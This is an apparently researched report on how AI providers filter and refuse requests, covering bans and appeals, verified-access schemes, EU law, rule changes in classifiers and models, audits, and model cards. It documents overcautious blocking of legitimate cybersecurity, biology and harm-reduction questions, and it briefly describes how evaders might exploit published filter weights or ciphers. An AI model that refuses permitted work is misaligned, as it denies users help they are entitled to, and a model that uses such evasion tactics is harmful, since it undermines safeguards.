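According to figures Anthropic publishes, it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. In the previous six months, it overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, or about 3%.

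Both rates are well below the 30% for platforms under the DSA, but Anthropic doesn't necessarily make fewer mistakes. It also bans accounts for reasons unrelated to content, such as their owners' location, and its reviewers may be harder to persuade. The increase from 3% to 11% could mean that initial decisions got worse or that reviews got better. None of these figures measures how often Claude's classifiers wrongly block individual requests.

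OpenAI publishes less than Anthropic about bans and appeals, according to No AI Lockout, a campaign site that tracks account bans. The site found no comparable public table from OpenAI.

### Complaints and what came of them

Some of the best-documented complaints concern cybersecurity, where legitimate work can look much like an attack. Most of the evidence comes from users' own reports, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

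In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a recruiter describes losing a ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse". The recruiter had been pasting in résumés from candidates for security jobs, which would naturally mention hacking. OpenAI rejected the appeal with what looked like a standard message and said it would consider no more requests. The recruiter suspected that no person had read the appeal, but an outsider can't check this. Under Article 20, a platform couldn't decide such an appeal using software alone.

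Another user, in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, lost verified access because of a change of payment plan. An email from OpenAI told the user to contact Support about any error. The user knew what OpenAI had decided and had somewhere to complain, but Support replied that it couldn't override the verification result.

In a third complaint, *Cyber blocks*, a developer who used Claude through the programming tool Cursor reported that most prompts for a security product were being blocked. Anthropic's form sent the developer to Cursor, which replied that it was still working on verified access and would offer it to large customers first. By October, Anthropic had opened its scheme to third-party platforms, but users still need an enrolment link from the platform.

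Other complaints ended better. In AppSec Santa (2026), a security researcher describes being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved for verified access that afternoon. OpenAI reported that it had resolved a mass suspension of accounts on 5 July 2026. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, however, some users were still trying to get their accounts back, and a reply said that any remaining suspension probably needed individual review.

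Complaints from many people can also push a provider to change the filter itself. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* says users reported a surge of false positives after Claude Opus 4.7 was released. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that one independent tester of Fable 5 had nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions refused. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*. Unlike most successful individual appeals, such a change can help people who never complained.

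### Exemptions for verified professionals

Both companies offer security professionals exemptions from some of their filters. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. The lowest, for defensive work, is open to individuals, and Anthropic aims to decide on those applications within two days. The higher tiers cover authorised attacks on systems and are open only to organisations. Applicants must verify their identity, and most must let Anthropic retain their data. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

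In the approval letter *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (September 2026), Anthropic told a company that its accounts would no longer face default blocks on dual-use security work, such as basic penetration testing. Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden in every tier.

OpenAI's Daybreak scheme has two levels, Blue and Red. Individuals need a paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key. OpenAI also considers how applicants intend to use the access and whether they can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, so an honest professional with an ordinary job may not be approved. For biology, Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for organisations that do legitimate research.

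These schemes help people whose work is blocked repeatedly, but they aren't appeals. Approval changes how a rule applies to the applicant, but it doesn't mean an earlier block was wrong. Anyone without the exemption will still be blocked for the same request. The schemes are at least public, unlike Facebook's exemptions for prominent users, and applicants can read the main requirements.

Verification for cybersecurity or biology work would not help someone who asks how to space doses of an illegal drug. Even if a provider created a similar scheme for drug support workers, the people at risk would have to ask a professional or give the provider proof of their identity and evidence of their drug use.

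### Arguing with a model and appealing against a filter

The claim that filters are easier to contest depends mainly on the records they can produce. A provider could store the blocked content, the clause, the policy and classifier versions, the score and the threshold. A reviewer could then check the decision against the rule in force at the time and, if the classifier takes the policy as input, rerun the message without the clause. A record of a learned refusal could include the model version and the conversation, but not a clause that the model can be shown to have applied.

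This advantage depends on what records the provider stores and whether users can benefit from those records. Anthropic and OpenAI may keep detailed internal records, but their documented notices don't identify a clause or a policy version. A user who disputes a block therefore has to argue that the message was harmless in general, not that a particular exception covered it.

A user can reply to a learned refusal immediately. Someone whose question about doses was refused could explain that they will take the drug anyway and want to avoid an overdose. The model might then answer within seconds, without a form or an identity check. It can reverse its own refusal, which a support worker may not be able to do.

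Winning an argument with a model sets no precedent, so the next person has to persuade it again. People who write or lie well may do better than others. The model may also keep refusing for as long as the user argues, and nobody else has to review the case.

Users can add an explanation after a filter blocks them too, and the classifier may consider it. Anthropic advises editing the earlier message, because the original could trigger the filter again if it stays in the conversation. Editing may get the user an answer, but it doesn't contest the decision, and the provider may never learn that the original should have passed.

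Filters have a clearer advantage when a provider wants to exempt someone, because it can relax a classifier for one account without retraining the model. This doesn't remove learned refusals, and Anthropic warns approved users that they may still encounter both these and classifier blocks. OpenAI also offers approved organisations separate cyber models, which suggests that relaxing a standard model's filters isn't always enough.

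A security company that is blocked often can identify the pattern and apply for an exemption, so it will probably find a filter easier to contest than a model's refusal. Someone with one urgent question about doses may find a model that can take an explanation into account more useful than a filter with a feedback button.

### Whether European law covers either kind of refusal

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. According to the announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet additional duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to users' wellbeing and fundamental rights.

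The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that many conversations don't involve a web search and that the status of the chat function is still unsettled. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

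Even if ChatGPT counts as a search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act, users wouldn't gain a right to appeal against a refused answer. Search engines have to publish their terms under Article 14, but the duty to give reasons for a decision (Article 17) applies to hosting services, and the appeal routes (Articles 20 and 21) apply to online platforms. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues that ChatGPT's search function is a hosting service because it stores users' feedback. If a court accepted this, OpenAI might owe users statements of reasons, but users still couldn't appeal under Articles 20 and 21, because a private conversation lacks the public audience that makes a service an online platform.

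Article 17 also concerns restrictions based on information the user provided. Banning someone for the content of their prompts fits that description fairly well. A filter that blocks a prompt might fit too, if a court regarded the block as a partial suspension of the service. An output filter is a harder case because the model generated the blocked text. A learned refusal is harder still because the service hasn't removed anything.

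Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) makes a similar distinction between training and enforcement. It says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the DSA. It describes Claude's training as "safety-by-design", in addition to the content moderation the company reports, and discusses classifiers separately as part of enforcement. On that reading, some filter decisions could appear in the statistics the law requires, but a refusal written by Claude would not.

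The outside dispute bodies have not filled this gap. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists six services: Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. A person could ask the centre to review the removal of a post about spacing doses from any of these services, but not a chatbot's refusal to answer a question on the same subject.

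## Changing a rule: editing text, retraining a classifier or retraining the model

Complaints sometimes reveal that a system is applying a bad rule correctly. Suppose a provider forbids all help with using controlled drugs, then decides after enough complaints to allow harm-reduction information, including advice on spacing doses, but not help with buying drugs. How much work this change takes depends on where the provider keeps the rule.

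### One change in three systems

| | Policy-as-input classifier | Fixed-policy classifier | Learned refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What staff rewrite | The sentence on drug use | The labelling instructions | The model specification |
| What they do next | Test the new text and switch to it | Relabel affected examples, add new ones, retrain, reset the threshold, test | Produce new training conversations, change how training scores answers, retrain, test |
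| What else could change | Other verdicts under that policy | Any verdict | Any answer the model gives |
| How to undo it | Restore the old text | Restore the old classifier | Restore the old model, losing its other improvements |

Editing the text is by far the quickest way to change a rule. In *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), OpenAI put the time for a policy change at hours instead of months. According to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*, the months are how long it can take to train human moderators, so the comparison isn't with retraining a classifier. OpenAI's method also had a slower last step. Once GPT-4's labels matched a person's, OpenAI trained a smaller, cheaper model on those labels to do the actual moderation. That model would presumably need retraining after each edit.

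In *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026), Meta researchers Ahmed, Qin and Huang write that retraining a fixed-policy classifier that moderates text, images and video "typically takes weeks", including data collection and labelling. A text-only classifier trained on generated examples could be quicker.

Suleymanov and colleagues call the delay between a new requirement and an updated classifier the "alignment lag". In their system, CourtGuard, two language-model agents argue about whether content breaks a policy and a third decides. They gave it a policy on Wikipedia vandalism without retraining it, and it classified 90 of 100 edits correctly. But a language model can probably recognize vandalism without a policy, so the result is weak evidence that CourtGuard would follow an unusual rule.

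This flexibility adds to the cost of checking every message. According to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*, OpenAI recommends run-time policies where harms change quickly or examples are scarce, and where speed matters less than good, explainable labels. If a provider revises its drug rule once every few years, a fixed-policy classifier may cost less overall, even if each revision takes weeks.

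Retraining a model to change what it refuses can take little computing power. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) used a single data-centre chip to change what a model with 8 billion parameters refuses. A model the size of GPT-6 or Claude would need far more computing power. Users also have to wait until the provider releases the new model.

### Testing an edit

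To test the change, the provider needs a group of messages whose verdicts should change from "block" to "allow", such as questions about doses, intervals and test strips. It also needs a group whose verdicts should stay the same, made up of questions about buying drugs and ordinary messages. The provider runs both groups before and after the edit with the same classifier, threshold and reasoning setting. If it upgrades the classifier at the same time, it can't tell which change altered a verdict.

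A classifier may still block some questions about doses after the rule changes. SingGuard was right 72% of the time when new rules allowed normally unsafe content. The provider could change its rule in an afternoon, but at that rate SingGuard would still block 56 of 200 questions about doses, even though the published policy now allowed them. DynaGuard might do worse, since it changed its verdict in only 36% of cases when researchers deleted the rule that the content broke. With a classifier like that, the main effect of quick editing is that the written policy stops matching the classifier's behaviour sooner.

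Establishing that nothing else changed is harder. Suppose the provider tests 600 messages whose verdicts should stay the same, and none changes. The true rate of unwanted changes could still be as high as 0.5%, because the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is then roughly three divided by the number of tests. On a service with a million messages a day, that would be 5,000 changed verdicts a day. The provider can look for rarer problems by running the new version on real traffic without letting it block anything, as Anthropic did with its newer classifiers, and reading the messages on which the old and new versions disagree.

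Retraining complicates this comparison. In the experiment by Gomez and colleagues, two versions of a toxicity classifier that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 8.3% of texts. A developer who compares an old classifier with a retrained one will therefore find some changed verdicts unrelated to harm reduction. To separate the effect of the new labels from that of the random seed, the developer would have to train several versions on the old labels and several on the new ones.

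A version history, like the dated versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, lets people check old decisions against the rules in force at the time. Someone whose question about doses was blocked in March could find out whether the March policy allowed it. For a classifier, the history should also record the model version, the threshold and the test results.

### Letting software rewrite the policy

If too many questions about doses remain blocked, the obvious next step is to reword the policy. Zentropi's *Optimizing our Policy Optimizers* (2026) announces tools that automate this for the company's customers. "Policy-only correction" generates many revisions of a policy, runs the CoPE classifier with each one on the customer's labelled examples, and keeps the revisions whose results best match the labels. "Label-only correction" treats the policy as right and proposes new labels for examples that conflict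 with it. "Auto-optimization" alternates between the two until neither brings further improvement.

Zentropi has a good reason to correct labels, because a label can only be right or wrong under a particular policy. A provider that starts to allow harm-reduction advice has to relabel its old questions about doses before it can test the new text. But the tool can also correct the labels when the policy is wrong. If staff have already relabelled those questions as allowed and the policy still forbids them, label-only correction would propose changing the labels back. Someone who knows what the provider intended has to decide whether the labels or the policy should change.

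Rewriting the text of policies that Zentropi describes as already mature raised their F1 scores by an average of 8.4%. Auto-optimization raised them by 11.2%, but Zentropi measured this against labels that the tool itself had corrected, so the higher figure partly reflects how well the tool made the policy and the labels agree. Zentropi doesn't report whether it scored the revisions on examples that the tool hadn't used to choose them. If it reused the same examples, the gains on new messages would probably be smaller.

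Software can also draft a policy from a brief specification. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), a classifier averaged an F1 of 0.75 with such drafts, 0.68 with no policy, and about 0.85 with a policy written by people.

As with rewording by hand, the text may end up suiting the classifier better than people. Zentropi describes the result as a policy "better articulated for machine interpretation". A Google experiment reported in *The Safety Operator* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2026) went much further, automatically adjusting the safety instruction of a small Gemma chatbot. One version, a set of numbers that nobody could write out as words, reduced both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests by about 4 percentage points. The researchers also tried requiring readable additions to the original instruction. These still had broken grammar, and the best result reduced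 harmful answers by 3 points, with no clear effect on refusals of harmless requests.

The margins of error were wide, so the readable version may not be worse. Zentropi's tools also revise ordinary prose, so a likelier problem there is that policies will accumulate odd clauses whose purpose nobody remembers. An operator could check for this by asking people who haven't seen the labels to apply the old and new texts to the same messages. If they agree with one another less under the new text, the revision has made the rule worse for people, even if it improved the classifier's results.

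### Case libraries and separate descriptions

An operator can also change the examples a system consults and leave both the model and its instructions alone. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, describe a system of this kind from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu:

1. A model turns each post into a structured description that includes the riskiest passages word for word.
2. Software finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of past posts that moderators have labelled.
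3. Each of these cases votes for its own label if it is similar enough to the new post. The required similarity differs from case to case.
4. The label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough, a person decides.

To allow harm-reduction advice, moderators would use keywords and sample questions to find the cases about doses in the library, then change their labels. Any case they missed would still count as a vote to block. If the 16 cases closest to a new question all concerned doses and the moderators had relabelled only seven, the system would still block the question by nine votes to seven.

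Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, using 40,000 for the case library, 5,000 to set the required similarities and 5,000 for testing. They then introduced four exemptions, which changed the correct label of 10,000 of the posts. One exemption covered legal education and advice on preventing risks, which is close to the harm-reduction exception. CaseLaw's average precision across four risk levels fell from 84.6% to 82.9%, while a fine-tuned classifier's fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. A general model given the policy in its prompt scored about 50% before the change and 46% after.

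The comparison may be unfair to the fine-tuned classifier, because CaseLaw's library had the revised labels and the classifier may not have been retrained on them. The experiment shows that relabelling cases works, but not that it works better than retraining on the same labels. Relabelling also takes a lot of labour. If the affected posts were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 cases needed new labels. A smaller library would be easier to update but less accurate, since the average F1 was 64.0% with 1,000 cases and 83.8% with 40,000.

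A case library lets reviewers see which past decisions produced a verdict. But a user who wanted to know whether questions about doses were allowed would have to work it out from many cases. These cases are other people's posts, which the operator may not be free to publish. Each case also stores a moderator's reasons, but the reasons don't affect the vote, so they could be out of date without changing any verdict.

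Ahmed and colleagues keep a written policy but divide the work between two models. A content model describes an advertisement and the page it links to, without judging them. A policy model then decides whether the advertisement is misleading, using only this description and the policy. When a decision is wrong, a reviewer can check whether the description left something out or the policy model misjudged the description. In principle, changing a rule requires retraining only the policy model, which handles nothing but text.

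Dividing the work between two models didn't help much by itself. Before any training, the pair had an F1 score of 64.9% for recognising honest advertisements, compared with 64.1% for a single model. After three rounds of training both models, the score rose to 79.3%, while a conventional classifier scored 75.3%. A version trained without any real misleading advertisements reached 78.2%, so a provider could prepare to enforce a new prohibition before collecting any violations.

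Training the two models together also makes them less independent, because the content model learns to write descriptions that help the policy model apply the current rule. Under a ban on all help with drug use, it might learn to record that someone asked about taking a drug but omit that they wanted to avoid an overdose. If the provider later allowed harm-reduction advice, the missing detail would matter, and the provider might have to retrain both models. The researchers tested the design only on misleading advertisements, so their results don't show how well it handles such a change.

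### Side effects of retraining refusals

A provider that trains a model to stop refusing one kind of request can weaken its other refusals. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, collected the refusals that small models gave to requests in a broad category they called "safety", and trained the models to make those refusals less probable. They then repeated the training with added examples of refusals in other areas that the model should keep. These are the refusal rates for Mistral 7B:

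| Subject of the requests | Original model | After training | With examples of refusals to keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety (the target) | 94.0% | 36.6% | 40.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 10.0% | 69.5% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 16.7% | 26.0% |
| Privacy | 28.0% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| Toxicity | 100.0% | 96.5% | 94.0% |

The extra examples restored refusals on cybersecurity but only some of those on bias, medical and legal questions, and privacy. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 59.1% to 58.0%, so a developer who checked only its general competence would have missed the lost refusals.

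Removing refusals on cybersecurity, a narrower subject, did less damage. Refusals on safety fell from 94% to 64%, but most others barely changed. In the original model's activations, safety requests resembled those on every other subject, while cybersecurity requests mainly resembled safety ones. This fits the pattern of side effects, although two subjects are too few to establish a general rule. Harm-reduction advice is much narrower than "safety", so allowing it might also do less damage. But help with buying drugs is so closely related that the provider would have to test with particular care whether the model still refused it.

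Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse safe ones. López-Ávila and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Refusals of manipulative requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, and the rate of unsafe answers on three general tests of harmful requests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But the model also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2% before the training.

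They reduced this problem by training the model on pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless. For the drug rule, a pair could be a question about finding a dealer and one about spacing doses. On new pairs, adding this training data cut refusals of the harmless requests from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. The method doesn't produce a rule that people can read, but it trains and tests the model on both requests it should refuse and requests it should answer.

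Developers can also change refusals without retraining, by altering a model's activations while it runs. *Refusal Steering* (2025) used this method to raise refusals on politics from 25% to nearly 50%, with little effect on general prompts. When the researchers tried to reach 100%, the model refused most general prompts too.

### What a system prompt can change

A chatbot's developer can also add a sentence such as "You may give harm-reduction information about drugs" to the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation. Studies disagree about how much such a sentence changes refusals. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that safety training makes refusals "highly stable across system prompts", while *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) found that changing the prompt could raise or lower refusals substantially.

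Differences between the prompts may explain some of the disagreement. *Introspective Coupling* used prompts that described a setting, such as an after-school homework programme for children, and these very rarely turned an answer into a refusal. *Please refuse to answer me!* studied harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and one of its prompts put extreme emphasis on safety. The homework app's developer should therefore state the rule on doses, not just that the users are children.

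Even when a prompt changes how often a model refuses, the model may be no better at choosing what to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two effects in 13 models with these measures:

discrimination = z(share of unsafe requests refused) − z(share of safe requests refused)

reluctance to refuse = −½ × [z(share of unsafe requests refused) + z(share of safe requests refused)]

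Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A model can become less reluctant to refuse, and so refuse more of everything, while its discrimination stays the same.

Models' average reluctance to refuse was 0.55 with prompts that put answering first and 0.30 with prompts that put refusing first. All 13 models changed in this direction. For a model with typical discrimination between safe and unsafe requests, this change would raise refusals from 74% to 81% of unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% of safe ones. More detailed prompts, with explicit conditions and a default for doubtful cases, also made models refuse more, but didn't reliably improve their discrimination.

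There is less evidence for the most capable models, because the researchers tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each. But Dherin and colleagues' results for the small Gemma model fit the same pattern. Removing the model's one-sentence safety instruction raised harmful answers from 13.8% to 26.5% and cut wrongful refusals from 19.6% to 11.6%. By Gupta and Tanwisuth's measure, its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones hardly changed, at about 1.9 with the instruction and 1.8 without it.

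Most of these prompts set general priorities, so a specific permission for harm-reduction advice might work more precisely. It might also make the model more willing to discuss any drug, including where to buy it. A developer who adds this permission should therefore run the same two groups of test messages as a provider that edits a classifier's policy.

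## What an outside auditor needs besides the policy text

Suppose an outside auditor wants to check that the drugs charity's filter allows questions about spacing doses. The charity's published policy shows what the verdict should be, but the auditor needs more than the policy to find out what verdicts users get and why.

| What the provider discloses | What an auditor can learn from it |
| --- | --- |
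| Policy text, with internal guidelines and examples | Which verdict is correct, and where the rule has gaps |
| Classifier version and settings | Whether a test on another copy of the classifier applies to this service |
| Threshold, and what happens above it | How many wrongful blocks the provider accepts in order to catch more violations |
| Exempt users | Who can ignore the rule, and on what grounds |
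| Test set and its labels | How much an accuracy figure is worth, and whether the test covers the exceptions |
| Error rates by group | Whose messages the filter misjudges most often |
| Logs of decisions | What the filter did with real messages, and when it was switched off |

An auditor who has the policy, the classifier version and the threshold can rerun a blocked message and see how close its score was to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the message is a question about doses that the policy allows. If it scores 0.52, a small change to the threshold would let it through. If it scores 0.97, the classifier has probably learned the wrong rule or misapplied the policy.

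An auditor can use logs of blocked messages to estimate how many blocks were mistakes, but not how many violations the filter missed. Estimating the misses also requires reading messages that the filter allowed, where violations can be very rare. In the earlier example of a million requests, the filter missed 100 violations at the middle threshold, so a random sample of 10,000 allowed requests would contain about one. The auditor could read more of the requests that scored just below the threshold, but would then find few of the violations that the classifier scored as clearly harmless.

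### OpenAI's model card for its child-abuse classifier

The best recent example of disclosure is OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November 2026, which announced a classifier that detects images that may be child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Many services already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but this can't identify new ones. The classifier estimates whether an image contains abuse even if nobody has reported it before. Organisations that can review flagged images and report them to the authorities can apply to use it for free.

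A model card describes how a model works, what it is for and how well it performs. OpenAI (2026) published one with a classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first for any CSAM classifier.

Model cards had been common for other AI models for years. Without them, a safety engineer comparing abuse-detection products usually couldn't tell which method a vendor used, as François, Mitchell and colleagues explained in April 2026 in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*. Some developers train a classifier on confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. This second approach can miss abuse if the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit.

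OpenAI's card defines the classifier's categories and describes its design, intended uses and training data. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of such material in the United States, helped OpenAI train and test the classifier on images from past cases.

The offline evaluation, on images with known labels, includes results by age, race and sex. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

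An overall detection rate could easily hide a gap like this. If a tenth of the images were tagged "Black" and the classifier caught 88% of the rest, it would still catch 85% overall. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause. They also point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, and that the effect on real cases depends on how well the test images represent those cases.

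OpenAI also evaluated the classifier on images that users had uploaded. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would then be nearly twice as likely to be correct. But this comparison doesn't show what share of flags are correct, since the share could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 77%. It also leaves out abusive images that both tools missed.

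The early users' results are hard to compare because they measure different things. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM, a measure of precision at a high threshold. The video company invideo AI reported that one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but that figure also depends on when the company bans people. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This figure measures recall, so it doesn't include false alarms.

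ROOST praises the card for explaining why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on live traffic, where abusive images are much rarer. The card also says that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. A service that knows this can send more of the doubtful images to human reviewers and find another tool for video.

The researchers' main remaining concern is that no other developer of a CSAM classifier publishes a card, so nobody can tell whether the racial gap in OpenAI's classifier is unusually large. OpenAI also calls for shared, independent tests. François, who co-wrote the essay with Rodriguez, is ROOST's founding president. ROOST had reasons to welcome the release, since it worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to ROOST's review software, but the essay still gives prominence to the card's most damaging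 result.

An outside auditor can't easily repeat the tests, because possessing the images is illegal in most countries, but an auditor of the drug rule could write 100 questions about doses in an afternoon.

Even a complete card for a classifier can't cover how each service uses the classifier, because services choose their own thresholds, reviewers and penalties. OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will interrupt attempts to find abuse material, remove the flagged conversation and pause the user's access for 24 hours. Someone flagged by mistake could lose their own record of what they wrote, so an auditor would need OpenAI's logs to check the decision.

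### What developers disclose about their own filters

OpenAI's card is unusually detailed even by the company's own standards. The leading developers disclose different parts of the list:

| Developer | Examples of what it has published | Examples of what it hasn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | CSAM model card; test scores for its internal Safety Reasoner | Full internal policies; instructions to annotators |
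| Anthropic | Constitution for its chemical weapons classifiers; some refusal rates; totals for bans and appeals | The clause and policy version behind an individual block |
| Meta | Llama Guard's weights and category definitions | The revised version of the chatbot standards that leaked in 2025 |
| Google | ShieldGemma's weights and policy definitions | A model card for its CSAM classifier |

Meta and Google disclose a lot about classifiers they give to other developers. But an auditor who downloads Llama Guard doesn't learn which filters Meta runs on its own chatbot or where it sets the thresholds.

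OpenAI says ChatGPT Images 2.0 uses text classifiers to check the request, image classifiers to check uploaded pictures, and a final check on the generated image. A user whose request fails may not know which check stopped it, but a log could record this.

For the newer ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI reports results by policy area. In two areas, wrongdoing and a mixed group that includes religious figures, users would have seen an unsafe image in 1.5% to 3.3% of tests, depending on the model. OpenAI warns that its automated labels may contain errors. The tests also used a fixed set of adversarial prompts, so they don't measure how often the filters block ordinary users' harmless requests.

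A provider may also depend on another company's classifier. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists Safer, made by the child-safety organisation Thorn, among its tools. An auditor would need error rates from Thorn as well as OpenAI's threshold. François and colleagues report that Safer and Google's Content Safety API dominate the market for detecting new CSAM, and they found little standardised documentation for such tools.

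Anthropic's *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* promises information on child-safety testing in the company's model documentation. Such tests are useful, but an auditor can't tell whether the model or its filters stopped a harmful request unless the developer reports results for each separately.

A general description of training data doesn't help an auditor much. In its *OpenAI Transparency Report*, Stanford CRFM, which scores AI developers on disclosure, gave OpenAI a score of 0 on disclosing how it acquired the training data for two of its models, although OpenAI had said that the data came from public sources, partners, users and its own trainers. A provider could describe a classifier's training data just as broadly without revealing whether the data included any questions about harm reduction.

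### The argument for secrecy

Providers have a serious reason to withhold some of this information. The argument has four premises:

1. Some people try to get forbidden content past the filter.
2. Published details would tell them something they couldn't easily find out for themselves.
3. They would get more forbidden content through as a result.
4. The extra harm would outweigh the benefits of publication to everyone else.

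How much publication helps users who try to evade filters depends on what the provider publishes. If a policy forbids help with buying drugs but allows advice on doses, a buyer would learn little from reading it that they couldn't learn from a few test messages. A list of suspicious phrases, or the exact score each message receives, would be much more useful. Secrecy can protect a CSAM classifier more than the drug rule, because anyone testing the classifier has to upload illegal images and may be reported to the authorities.

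Even if evaders learn something from reading the policy, it may not help them. Someone looking for a dealer could read the harm-reduction exception and pretend to be worried about safety. But the exception covers only certain information, so the lie should get them advice on doses, not the name of a seller. Exceptions that depend on who users say they are, such as one for doctors, are easier to exploit.

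François and colleagues compare secrecy about detection models to "security through obscurity", which most cybersecurity experts reject as an only defence because attackers find weaknesses anyway. They recommend several layers of protection, so that one weakness isn't enough for an attacker to succeed. This is a good argument against relying on secrecy alone, but it doesn't show that publishing every weakness is harmless, because a secret threshold can be one of the layers.

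The benefits of publication also depend on what is published. Ordinary users need to know the rule, and safety teams need to know where the classifier fails, but few users would benefit from a list of suspicious phrases. The case for publishing rules and error rates is therefore stronger than the case for publishing every detail of how the filter detects violations.

#### Separating rules from detection methods

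A provider could publish its definitions, exceptions and borderline examples while keeping its test messages and detection signals private. This is fairly easy with a fixed-policy classifier, because the policy and the classifier are separate. Readers can learn, for example, that harm-reduction advice is allowed without learning which patterns the classifier uses.

Publishing a rule while keeping the detection method secret is harder with a policy-as-input classifier, because the written rule is part of the detection method. Publishing the weights as well makes the system more transparent to auditors, but it also lets an evader run the classifier on their own computer and try thousands of wordings before sending one to the real service. The provider could add private examples to the policy, but if those examples decide cases, users are again judged by guidelines they can't see.

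Detection methods can also become rules. For example, the Anthropic classifier bans teaching the model ciphers or new languages, which people could use to hide harmful requests. A provider that wants to keep such a method secret should at least tell users that some harmless content may trigger it, and let an auditor count how often this happens.

#### Giving vetted auditors more access

Some information is too sensitive to publish but safe to show to a few people. Logs of questions about illegal drugs, for example, contain private conversations and clues for people trying to evade the rules. An auditor could examine them under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the error rates.

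François and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for CSAM. A trusted body such as NCMEC or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation would keep a verified test set on a secure server. Developers would submit their classifiers without seeing the images. The server would return results by type of content, demographic group and origin, in a standard form that developers could include in model cards.

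This would make classifiers comparable and the public less dependent on companies' own tests. But the server would test only the classifier that a company submitted, so an auditor would still have to confirm that the company's product uses the same version, and check the threshold and exemptions the product applies. Outsiders also won't be much reassured if the company chooses the auditors and can stop them from publishing bad results.

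### Laws that require documents

Two American measures require AI developers to provide documents about their systems. Neither was written mainly for content filters.

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies to large language models that federal agencies buy. That December, the White House budget office (OMB) issued guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which sets out the order's two principles. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the models' answers, with some exceptions, such as when a user asks for them.

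The documents that agencies must request from vendors include an acceptable use policy and model, system or data cards, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The cards should summarise training, risks and mitigations, and give benchmark scores. ExecutiveGov says agencies may also ask for more, such as information on "enterprise-level controls" and changes made by third parties. But GovExec (2025) reports that agencies should avoid forcing vendors to disclose model weights.

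These requirements could cover a guard classifier indirectly. A vendor might list its filter among its mitigations or controls, and a filter that blocked questions about one political party would clearly be relevant to neutrality. But an acceptable use policy only tells customers what they may do with the model, and it needn't include the policy a classifier applies. The minimum set doesn't specifically require the classifier's policy, threshold or error rates.

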